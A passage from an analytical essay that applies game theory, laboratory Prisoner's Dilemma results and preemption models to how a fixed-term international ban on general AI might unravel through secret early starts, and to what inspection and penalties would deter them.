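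Beginners play erratically. For example, they might betray an opponent in round two and then try to make up. With practice, nearly everyone adopts a threshold strategy, which means they cooperate until a chosen round, as long as the opponent does too, and betray from then on. This reduces early betrayals, so cooperation appears to improve, but players also gradually choose earlier rounds to start betraying. In the eight-round game with the mildest payoffs, cooperation in round one rose to nearly 90 per cent over the session, while the most common round for a breakdown moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Selten and Stoecker had mostly seen the shift towards earlier betrayal, while Andreoni and Miller had mostly seen the drop in early betrayals as players adopted threshold strategies.

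Cooperation unravels slowly, so Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned and simulated 1,000 further games to see where the unravelling leads. In the mildest version of the game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a very long time, although it was still falling at the end of the simulation. In the other three versions, overall cooperation soon dropped below 10 per cent.

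In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) tested with real people what Embrey and colleagues had simulated. They recruited players online and brought them back every weekday for four weeks in August 2015. The 94 who stayed played up to 400 games of ten rounds. Cooperation unraveled during the first week, but the unraveling stopped after about day seven. One player described being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds and then starting to defect too, at first in round ten, later in round nine and finally in round eight. Overall cooperation never fell below 84 per cent.

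The reason seems to have been a minority of players whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators. In at least 80 per cent of their games, these 36 of the 94 players cooperated until their opponent betrayed them, although this earned them less than the others from the second day onwards. In a simulation without resilient cooperators, the selfish players ended up defecting from round one. When resilient cooperators made up 40 per cent of the players, most selfish players waited until round eight, nine or ten to defect, and the pattern held for 4,000 games. The minimum share that prevented a complete collapse of cooperation was about 10 per cent.

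This result is encouraging, with some reservations. The payoffs were more favorable to cooperation than is usual in the field. The players could also guess that they were meeting the same people repeatedly, which may have made them kinder. Mao and colleagues did not establish why the minority kept cooperating. Some mentioned fairness or the other person's welfare, and others thought cooperation was in their own interest.

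### How much depends on the payoffs

All these players behaved very differently depending on what they stood to gain or lose. In the experiment at New York University, both players earned 51 points in a round if they cooperated and 39 if they betrayed each other. In the mild version, a player who betrayed a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the harsh version, the figures were 87 and 5.

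Embrey and colleagues summarised each game in a single number. A player who is considering cooperation has to ask how likely the opponent is to be a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates until betrayed. The number is the chance at which joining in pays exactly as well as betraying from the start:

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from betraying a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with someone who betrays. Both g and ℓ are multiples of what mutual cooperation adds to each player's payoff per round, which is 12 points here. A high result means cooperation requires a lot of trust. The table shows it alongside what the students did from their sixteenth game on.

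| Game | Trust required | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, four rounds | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| Harsh, eight rounds | 41% | 57% | 33% |
| Mild, four rounds | 41% | 45% | 21% |
| Mild, eight rounds | 19% | 88% | 55% |

In the last round, no more than 4 per cent cooperated in any version. For the games in the two middle rows, a harsh one with eight rounds and a mild one with fewer, Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs so that both would require the same trust. First-round cooperation did not differ to a statistically significant degree between them. Length therefore seems to help mainly by making cooperation more valuable. If people cooperated in long games because they couldn't reason back through so many rounds, the eight-round game should have had more cooperation than the shorter one.

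In another simulation, Embrey and colleagues kept the habits and beliefs of the students from the mild eight-round game but gave them the harsh payoffs. Cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. Friedman and Oprea found a similar effect when players had eight turns a minute, with median cooperation ranging from 75 per cent under the easiest payoffs to zero under the hardest. When players could respond instantly, the same change in payoffs lowered it only from 93 to 81 per cent.

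### From the laboratory to a single ban

Laboratory players risk a few dollars, while a government that breaks a ban on general AI may be seeking lasting military and economic dominance. The table uses the formula for required trust to show roughly how the higher stakes change the trust required. It takes the yearly payoffs of the three-year ban, first with a breakout worth 3.2 and then with one worth 10. In both cases the advantage lasts one year, and a race follows.

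| Length of ban | Trust required, breakout worth 3.2 | Trust required, breakout worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 15% | no amount is enough |
| Five years | 7% | no amount is enough |
| Ten years | 3% | 6% |

With the original payoffs, the ban requires less trust than the mildest game at New York University, and a fairly suspicious government should be willing to try it. With the larger prize for breaking out, a ban shorter than six years fails even if each government is certain that the other would keep its word. The payoff for being left behind matters just as much. If it were −10 for one year instead of 0.6, and the prize for breaking out were back at 3.2, the ten-year ban would require 46 per cent trust instead of 3 per cent.

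These figures still assume that the loser recovers after a year. No experiment described here included a move that ended the game in one player's favour, so the laboratory evidence has little bearing on bans that a single successful breakout would end for good. It applies better to smaller violations, such as a project that would give one side a few months' head start.

Governments will also have no practice rounds. Inexperience could delay the final breakdown of cooperation, which comes earlier as players gain experience, but beginners did worse in the early part of the game. In the three ten-round experiments that Embrey and colleagues pooled, the first betrayal came on average between rounds 1.5 and 4.6 in people's first game, and between rounds 5.5 and 7.4 in their last. Laboratory beginners could repair a hasty betrayal in the next round, whereas a government that discovered a secret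 AI project might not give its rival a second chance. The United States and China are not complete beginners, because they have decades of practice with other agreements, but no government has experience with a ban on general AI.

Averages from experiments are a poor guide to a ban with very few players. In the month-long experiment, which had 94 players, the selfish majority behaved well because any opponent had roughly a 40 per cent chance of being a resilient cooperator. If a ban were led by two powers and each government had the same 40 per cent chance, there would be only a 16 per cent chance that both were resilient. Governments also aren't chosen at random from an online labour market. Those willing to sign a ban may be more sincere than most, but an election or a change of leader can replace a sincere government halfway through.

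Even so, reputation could work better between two governments than between anonymous students. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, some doubt about how the other player will behave can be enough to sustain cooperation, and intelligence agencies rarely remove all doubt about what a foreign leader would do. A government's reputation also affects its trade talks and other treaties, while the students never learned whom they had played.

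The evidence only partly supports the idea that expert advisers would make cooperation less likely because they can follow the induction to its conclusion. Cooperation among students didn't seem to depend on their failing to reason through many rounds, and the players in Kreps and colleagues' model cooperate although they reason perfectly. If the rival was ready to keep the three-year ban, an adviser who recommended racing from the first day would also be giving bad advice, since racing would bring 5.2 and waiting until the last year would bring 8.2.

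The more realistic danger is an adviser who reasons one or two steps ahead. Experienced students learned to betray just before they expected their opponents to, and advisers could recommend this without any experience. No one knows how many steps ahead they would reason, but the laboratory results suggest a few, or more if the prize is large.

Secrecy is probably the biggest difference between these experiments and an AI ban. Players in the experiments could see what their opponent had done, either immediately or after each round. Threshold strategies depend on that, and so does reputation, because a selfish player who can cheat unseen can still look sincere. Secrecy also delays a rival's response. Friedman and Oprea derived a formula from Radner's argument that predicted their students' cooperation fairly well. For a five-year ban with the original payoffs, it gives cooperation for 96 per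 cent of the term if each government can respond to a violation within a month, but only 51 per cent if a response takes a year. A formula fitted to one-minute games is not a reliable forecast for a treaty, but the direction of the effect is likely to be the same.

A student in an experiment can betray a partner at the last second with one click, but a government that wants a head start on the day a ban lifts has to begin months or years before.

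## Starting early to gain a head start

A government that wants to be ahead when the ban ends has to decide how early to start. It gains little if it starts too late, but an earlier start gives inspectors longer to find the project and means the government loses more of the ban's benefits if they do. It also has to guess when its rival will start.

### Moving just before the other

Economists call this kind of contest a preemption game. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Each firm has reasons to wait, such as the technology's falling price, but whoever adopts first earns more until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt in June, the other does better to adopt in May, and the first should then prefer April.

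Suppose that coming first after a ban is worth 6 points more to a government than coming second, and that each month of secret work before the restart takes away 1 point. If its rival plans to begin on the day of the restart, a government that begins a month early has a net advantage of 5 points. The rival would therefore rather begin two months early, and so on, until a government would have to begin six months early to be first. Six months of secret work would cancel the whole advantage, so neither government would care whether it came first or second. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that the threat of preemption makes the payoffs from coming first and second equal whenever there are two firms, but not always when there are more.

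Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can adopt late and together. This is the best result for the pair, and neither has a reason to jump ahead. In an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, firms committed to their dates in advance and always adopted at different times. Fudenberg and Tirole let firms react to each other, so a firm that jumps ahead can expect its rival to follow soon. By the same logic, two governments can both wait for the restart if the ban is worth more to each of them than a brief lead. Secrecy makes this harder because it delays the rival's response.

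### Preemption models of AI

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applied the idea to general AI. Two states compete to deploy it first, and the game ends when one does. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. A safe system is worth V, of which the state that comes second gets a share S, close to zero. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Deployment itself costs I. The two payoffs are

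First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a state that holds back suffers as much from its rival's mistake as from its own. It therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe does 1,000 in damage to each state, deployment takes 10 off the payoff and the loser gets nothing. The expected payoff is then −130 for going first and −200 for going second, so both states rush to deploy a system that each expects to make it worse off. If a catastrophe did 2,000 in damage instead, both payoffs would fall by 200 and going first would still be better by 70.

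Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. With these numbers it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Fear of a catastrophe can even make a state hurry more. If a state thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170, and a worse catastrophe would raise it further.

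Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so a state that waits will see its rival deploy. Under a ban, it is also possible that neither state deploys. In the example, that outcome is worth 0 to each, far better than −130, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. (This stops being true once the chance of a safe system passes about 92 per cent, because deploying alone then has a positive expected payoff.) The model is therefore more useful for predicting what states do after trust fails than for predicting whether it will fail. Going by the model, trust might fail when deployment is near. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while neither is close to deployment, but to set off a sprint near the end, when a state that learns it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

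Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about shared catastrophe. In their model, two firms keep improving a technology, which raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped for good. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop before the danger outweighs the profit from going further, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. The main difference from Tan is that one firm's restraint can bring about the other's. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Anthropic's Amodei agreed. If they meant it, their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model than to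 Tan's, at least while rivals can see what they are doing.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) looked at how large a first-mover advantage has to be to cause a rush. In their model, two companies each have an AI product that may be unsafe. They can release it now, or test it and release it in the next period if it passes. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives.

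In the simplest case, testing reveals every unsafe product, so both companies would make more money overall by waiting. Suppose each product has a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe, liability for an unsafe product is twice the profit from a safe one, and the two products' risks are moderately correlated. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, both companies wait if the first mover would keep 70 per cent of the market, and both rush if it would keep 95 per cent. At 80 per cent, each company does whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call this last case a race driven by fear of missing out.

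When tests are poor, the opposite can happen, and each company waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. Such waiting would be welcome at a restart, but it depends on the model's assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after the first accident, which suits chatbots better than superintelligence.

### How early a government would begin

None of these models includes a date on which forbidden work becomes lawful. Gan's model does, but its breakout payoff applies only if the time left on the ban is longer than the cheat needs to overtake its rival. Gan does not say what a shorter head start would be worth. The calculation below does not come from any of these papers, and its numbers are only illustrative.

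A government begins secret work s months before the restart, while its rival waits. If nobody discovers the project, the government is s months ahead at the restart, and each month of lead is worth g. Inspectors discover such a project at a rate of m per month. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance each month, or 20 months on average until discovery. Discovery eliminates the lead, because the rival starts work too.

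Suppose first that the only other penalty is the end of the ban, so that both governments lose its remaining months. A government that begins one month early can lose at most one month of the ban, and will probably lose none of it. Beginning two months early doubles its possible lead, but also doubles the chance of discovery and the time at stake. The expected loss therefore grows roughly with the square of s, while the gain grows only with s. In the table, a month of the ban is worth ten times as much as a month of lead, with g = 1 and m = 0.05.

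| Months early | Expected gain from the lead | Expected loss from ending the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.75 |

The best choice is to start about 1.7 months early, or almost nine months early if a month of the ban were worth only as much as a month of lead. Doubling the rate of discovery halves both figures, but no rate brings them to zero, so under these assumptions some early start is always better than none.

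A penalty that outlives the ban changes this. Suppose that discovery also brings a fixed cost F, such as years of sanctions, which is the same whether inspectors find the project a year or a week before the restart. To keep the formula simple, ignore the lost months of the ban. Beginning one month earlier adds g to the lead, but it also adds a chance m of losing the whole lead and paying F. The two balance when g = m(gs + F), so the best early start in months is

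s = 1/m − F/g

If the result is negative, the government does best to wait. The first term is the average time to discovery, and the second is the penalty expressed in months of lead. With g = 1, the formula gives these early starts:

| Average time to discovery | F = 5 | F = 10 | F = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months (m = 0.025) | 35 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| 20 months (m = 0.05) | 15 months | 10 months | none |
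| 10 months (m = 0.1) | 5 months | none | none |

Better inspection and heavier penalties can therefore partly substitute for each other. If the penalty is 10 and the rate of discovery is 0.05, doubling either one removes the early start.

At m = 0.05 and F = 10, the government accepts a 39 per cent risk of discovery in exchange for a ten-month lead. Its rival faces the same trade-off, because a month of work is worth the same whether it closes a gap or widens a lead. If both start ten months early, neither gets ahead, and inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the projects. Both would have done better if neither had started early, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's game.

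Still, neither government in this example starts more than ten months early, so a five-year ban would hold for more than four years, a much better result than backward induction gives. This depends on the penalty F remaining credible, and a government with its own secret project may be reluctant to expose and punish its rival's. If both governments came to believe that nobody would impose F, each would start 20 months early instead of ten.

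### What a month of lead is worth

So far every month of lead has had the same value, which is unlikely to be true of general AI.

A lead of a few weeks may be worth nothing, for example if the rival could copy the new methods in that time. Suppose that only leads of three months or more are useful, that there is again no lasting penalty, and that a month of the ban is worth as much as a month of lead. An early start is then worthwhile only if it is shorter than the average time inspectors take to find the project. If that average is under three months, inspections deter every useful early start. Without the three-month minimum, they could only make the early start shorter.

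A rival that is already behind may need a head start of more than three months. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a ban froze that gap and both sides resumed at the same pace, China would have to resume more than seven months early to take the lead. The United States would keep its lead without cheating, although it might still cheat out of fear that China had done so.

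A lead could also compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Choi and colleagues describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a company with better internal models makes faster progress on the next one. In the example with m = 0.05 and F = 10, if each further month of lead is worth 3 per cent more than the one before, the best time to start moves from ten months before the ban ends to about 18. At 5 per cent, it is more than five years before the end, so a government under a five-year ban would do best to start on the first day.

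How strongly leads compound is uncertain. Gan assumes that getting from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. In this scenario, research is ten times faster at the end than at the start for the same amount of computing, and the second half of the distance takes only about three months. A project that was three months ahead would be finished when an equal rival was halfway. The lead would still be three months, but the gap in ability would have grown, and a government could use it before the rival finished.

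Copying, by contrast, shrinks a head start. In Gan's example, a follower does its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in some races where the follower cannot overtake the leader, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to preempt the follower. If the follower can leapfrog the leader, for instance through a lucky discovery, competition continues.

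AI research has produced many surprises, so a government could hardly count on a lead of a few weeks to decide the contest. It might still be unwilling to let its rival have that lead. The possibility that a small lead would compound probably matters more to a ban than the best estimate of how much it would, because each government has to allow for its rival believing that it would.

### Whether a halt stores up progress

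The value of a head start also depends on how fast AI develops after the restart. If chips and methods keep improving during the halt, developers can use all the improvements at once when it ends. People who write about AI call this stored-up potential an overhang, and some oppose a pause because of it.

Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, with or without a halt, and is therefore 64 times larger after three years. The 18 months of development described above would then take only 3.6 months, and a one-month lead would be about 28 per cent of the race instead of 6 per cent.

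By the same equations, a government that could secretly use as much computing power as a full-speed programme would need to start four and a half months before the end of a three-year halt to finish on the day the ban lifts. With a tenth of that computing power, it would need to start 22 months before the end. With 1.5 per cent, the share of chips that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors might miss, it could not finish during the halt even if it started on the first day.

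AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that a halt builds up so much potential for faster progress afterwards. The research group searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology's progress and faster growth followed. The nearest case it found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed, though not quite enough to return to the old trend.

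AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened after scientists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974. Investors and skilled people move to other fields. Makers of an important component have less reason to improve it when they lose a major customer, and AI developers are very large customers for advanced chips.

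*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 post, adds that researchers often have to try one idea before developing the next, however many chips they have. Using the potential stored up during a pause could therefore take nearly as long as making the same progress without one. In reply, a reader calculated that over a three-year pause, chips would become 64 times better for the money, algorithms would also improve 64-fold, and companies would become willing to spend eight times more. Together these would allow a training run about 32,000 times larger.

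The reader's figure for chips looks far too high. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would slightly more than double in three years. Gan's factor of 64 is for total installed computing power, which can grow much faster than chips improve if companies keep buying them. The main dispute is over whether companies would keep buying chips during a ban.

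How much companies could build up during a ban depends on what it covers. Several readers of the post pointed out that a limit on the largest training runs would leave companies free to sell existing models, improve their algorithms and buy chips for both. One of them thought this would leave about 90 per cent of the problem in place. For a narrow ban, that view seems a better guide than the evidence from other technologies, since AI companies with paying customers would not have to depend on hopes for the next model. A ban that also restricted research and the supply of chips would allow less of this build-up.

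The value of a head start also depends on how governments lift the limits. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the likely result somewhere between a return to the old pace and a complete catch-up, and lists as an open question whether the limits would be lifted suddenly or gradually. If governments raised them in steps, as Finke expects, nobody could use three years of improvements in the first month, so a short head start would be worth less.

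### Preparing without breaking the ban

A developer can improve its position during the ban without training a forbidden system. It can build data centres, secure electricity, buy chips, hire researchers, collect training data and test new methods on small models. These steps are lawful unless the ban covers them. The penalty for discovery in the earlier formula is then zero, so the developer's only reasons to hold back are the expense and the risk that development is never allowed to resume.

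A fixed end date reduces that risk. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and the quickest frontier facility to date took about four months to build. A company sure of the end date could therefore wait until the last year and still have its buildings ready. This would affect rivals in much the same way as an early start, as when Japan designed new battleships before the naval treaties lapsed in 1936.

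Finke proposes widening the limits to cover preparation, which would also affect the politics of renewal. When a ban has a fixed term, everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to press governments for or against renewal. A company that had just spent billions on an idle data centre, betting that the ban would expire, would have a strong reason to oppose an extension, so its preparations would make expiry more likely.

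Research on algorithms is harder to limit than the construction of data centers. In the 2026 forum dialogue *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs argued that research on new capabilities doesn't need much computing power. In this view, few outsiders attempt it today because they expect the leading companies to get there first, and a ban that held those companies back would give outsiders more reason to try. The contributor doubted that a ban on training new systems could last more than three or four years without defection. That number is a guess, but the point about outsiders is plausible, and it means that more groups could be competing when the ban ends than had signed up to it. The limits on research that Scher and colleagues propose would partly prevent this.

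Lawful preparation has some benefits for a ban. Two governments that can both prepare openly have less need to cheat, and if they prepare equally, neither gains a lead. But preparation also brings everyone closer to general AI, so a secret project needs less time to finish and inspectors have less time to find it. A data centre built for a company's existing services can hide such a project, because the same chips can run both.

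Governments could limit the danger by regulating how long each side would need to build the forbidden system. The nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, and *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes similar controls for an AI pause. Applied to the end of a ban, such controls would limit how many chips and how much unused capacity each side could gather before the restart. A government that began a few weeks early would then still be most of a year from the forbidden system when the ban lifted. To get further, it would have to start earlier or exceed the limits on chips and buildings, which are easier to inspect than research.

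## Detecting a secret advance before a scheduled restart

To protect a government that keeps the ban, inspectors must find its rival's secret project while the government still has time to respond. The response window, as Gan calls it, is how long the government has to discover the project and restart its own programme before the rival overtakes it. Gan models how this window changes over a 36-month halt.

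### A follower that keeps going

At the start of Gan's halt, the leading country has AI that can do the work of a machine learning engineer, and the follower is six months behind. Both stop improving their systems but continue safety research. Suppose the follower then secretly resumes improving its systems.

The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first it gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader, but a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. As the gap closes, the follower relies more on its own research, which is slow. The leader therefore has 12 months to find the project and restart, or ten months to find it if restarting takes two.

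This is true only on the first day, because computing power in Gan's model keeps doubling every six months during the halt. Doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, so research gets twice as fast each year. A secret project that begins later starts from the same systems but with more chips. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it begins after one year, and 5.74 months if it begins after two.

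The leader's visible advantage stays the same throughout the halt, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project would find it in time if the cheating began at the start of the halt. If it began in month 12, they would find it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to sign

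Gan represents monitoring with a rate, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find an existing project. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw).

Monitoring first has to make cheating a bad bet. With the payoffs used for the three-year ban, a government gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from the race that follows if its rival finds out in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

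3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

So e^(−mw) can be at most 1.5/2.2, which means mw must be at least 0.383. For a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319. At that minimum rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a project.

Monitoring also has to be light enough that both governments still prefer the ban. Gan assumes that it reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Without a ban, each gets 1.0 from racing, so each will sign only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0. The highest m that either will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

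Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window of 6.89 months. If the leader has less time than that, the monitoring needed to deter the follower costs more than the ban is worth.

| Month in which cheating begins | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff from the ban, less monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
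| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. Until then, both governments can do better under the ban than in a race. In month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race than pay for them.

This kind of deterrence leaves a lot of risk. Even at the highest rate that both would pay for, a breakout begun on the first day would have a 51 per cent chance of going undiscovered for 12 months. To get that chance below 10 per cent, each government would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the ban. Deterrence would do little to reassure a government that couldn't rely on its rival to weigh the odds as Gan does.

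### What moves the date

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window shrinks to 3.45 months and the ban is supportable through month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the window grows to 13.79 months, which is longer than the leader has even on the first day, so the ban never begins.

A slow restart also makes the last supportable date earlier. The date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to get its programme running again, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. This is a reason to keep research teams and data centres ready, although the same readiness would help a government that wanted to cheat.

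The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's original case, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If the follower matched the leader's safety knowledge throughout a 36-month halt, the simulated risk of catastrophe would fall by 32 per cent. Gan applies that cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game, which raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each government is willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window shrinks to 5.44 months, and the ban can be supported through month 25.5. Verifying the safety research would add to the monitoring bill, but the ban would still last longer if the increase were less than 27 per cent.

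### Why equal rivals have less time

A follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader stops, but one that does its own research doesn't. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader and keeps it six months behind, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such a ban could never begin at the original cost, but it could at half that cost.

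In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that China's best models trailed American ones by "several months or more". Gan assumes roughly the same lag, but its cause matters as much as its length. *AI breakout time* describes Chinese companies as heavily dependent on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, a halt would slow them considerably. If they could keep pace without distillation, Gan's formula implies that a six-month lead would be long enough only against a follower with at most about 36 per cent of the leader's computing power.

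Between countries of equal ability, one that cheats takes the lead as soon as it makes any progress. If any lead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring would help. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed development from the start of the halt. If six months of progress is decisive, a ban between equals is never supportable. If it takes nine months of progress, the ban is supportable until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4.

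The leader might also cheat. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to find out, but growing computing power would speed up the leader's secret project too. If 12 months' worth of progress is enough for the leader to win, the follower's window becomes shorter than the leader's, and the date again falls to month 12.4.

### What the scheduled restart changes

These dates apply only if enough time remains in the ban for a cheat to succeed. If too little time remains, the leader restarts on schedule, whether or not anyone has reported the cheating. A government that complies with the ban is exposed only until it can respond to the cheating or the ban ends, whichever comes first.

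In Gan's 36-month halt, the follower needs 4.2 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts after month 31.8, it will still be behind when the leader restarts, even if there are no inspectors. The last 4.2 months are therefore the only part of the halt in which a breakout can't succeed in this model, whereas in backward induction defection starts in the last period because nothing can deter it there.

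The weak period comes earlier, from month 18.9 to month 31.8, when a breakout has time to succeed and the monitoring needed to deter it costs too much. A shorter ban of 25.8 months could avoid this. In month 18.9, the follower would need 6.89 months to catch up and would have exactly that long left. From then on, the time left would fall faster than the time needed. Gan doesn't calculate this limit, but it follows from adding the critical window of 6.89 months to the last supportable date, month 18.9.

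| Case | Monitoring affordable until month | Longest ban without a weak part |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 | 25.8 months |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 | 30.9 months |
| Equal rivals, 12 months' progress decisive | 12.4 | 19.3 months |
| Equal rivals, nine months' progress decisive | 5.7 | 12.6 months |

At half the monitoring cost, the whole 36-month halt passes. An end date can therefore protect a ban against breakout if it comes soon enough. Renewal would remove that protection. If governments extended a two-year ban for another two years just before it ended, a cheat that needed 5.74 months would have plenty of time.

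### A short lead that covers a lot of ground

The time left limits how many months a late cheat can gain, but not how much progress it can make in those months. Suppose two equal countries halt, and one secretly runs a full-speed programme for the last three months. By Gan's equations, those three months at the end of a one-year halt produce as much progress as 4.8 months would have produced at the start. The equivalent is 8.5 months for a two-year halt and 14.2 months for a three-year halt.

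In the last case, the honest country would need only about 2.6 months after the restart to reach the same point, because its own computing power has grown too. Until then, the gap in ability would equal what used to take more than a year of development.

Gan's game does not assign a payoff to such a head start, since the payoff of 3.2 is only for a breakout that succeeds before the ban ends. The payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint is also too high for the last months if a race follows, since both governments will soon get something closer to 1.0.

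Gan's payoff formula gives a rough estimate of what a late head start is worth. In a race that starts level, each government can expect half of the control that AI will bring, and its payoff is 1.0. If a late head start raised one government's share to 55 per cent, its payoff would be 1.12. That gain of 0.12 is much smaller than the 0.7 a government gains by breaking out of mutual restraint. But inspectors have so little time to find a project that starts three months before the ban ends that their chance is only 15 per cent, even with the most intensive inspections both governments would pay for. The threat of an early restart hardly matters by then, because the rival will restart soon anyway. To deter a government from cheating, a penalty that outlasted the ban would have to reduce its payoff by about 0.66, more than five times what it hoped to gain.

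### What the first defector gains

In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a simpler test for comparing agreements. They prefer the one that would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the race.

Aarne and Petrie apply this to a proposed security processor on every AI chip, which could either prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip or block forbidden uses altogether. They think agreements based on reporting are probably more stable. If the chips blocked forbidden uses, a government that secretly learned to defeat the lock could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. With reporting alone, the rival could abandon the agreement and use its own chips without restriction as soon as it learned of the violation. The exception would be if breaking the rules for a few hours were enough to win, which they did not consider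 very plausible in 2025. They also warn that if an agreement based on reporting collapsed, the unlocked chips would allow an extremely fast and dangerous race.

In their model, the ban is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, defection doesn't pay when

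U × (1 − p) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government needs a 74 per cent chance of winning before it would defect. The required chance falls to 56 per cent if winning is worth 2.

These thresholds assume that the alternative to defecting is a ban that continues. Just before a restart, the alternative is a lawful race between two equal countries, each with an even chance of winning. With the first set of numbers, that race is worth 0.675 to each. A government can then do better by defecting if that raises its chance of winning above 50 per cent at all. A late defection adds only a little to that chance, so it looks harmless by Aarne and Petrie's test, but even a small gain can make defecting worthwhile when a race is coming anyway. If both governments expected the restart to be worth as much as the ban, the threshold would return to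 74 per cent.

### How far back the damage spreads

In Gan's model, a scheduled end makes late breakouts impossible but leaves a motive for small, late violations. These violations need not end the whole ban, because the earlier a government starts, the more likely it is to be discovered, and at some point the threat of restarting is enough to deter it.

In the original 36-month example, that threat is too weak for affordable monitoring to deter a breakout between months 18.9 and 31.8. Two governments that foresee this would expect the halt to fail in month 18.9, which would then become the real end date. A follower that started after about month 9.6 couldn't catch up by then, and affordable monitoring would deter a breakout begun earlier. By this reasoning the halt loses almost half its term, rather than all of it as full backward induction would imply.

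The true loss could be larger. A halt that both sides expect to last 19 months is worth less to them than one that lasts 36, so they would pay less for inspectors and the date would become earlier still. Gan's payoffs don't vary with the length of the halt, so the game can't show how early the date would finally be.

### Whose computing power grows

The response window shrinks because the follower's secret project gets more computing power every month. A treaty could do more to change this assumption than any other in the model. If the secret project had only the chips it hid at the start, its catch-up time would stay the same and the halt could last much longer.

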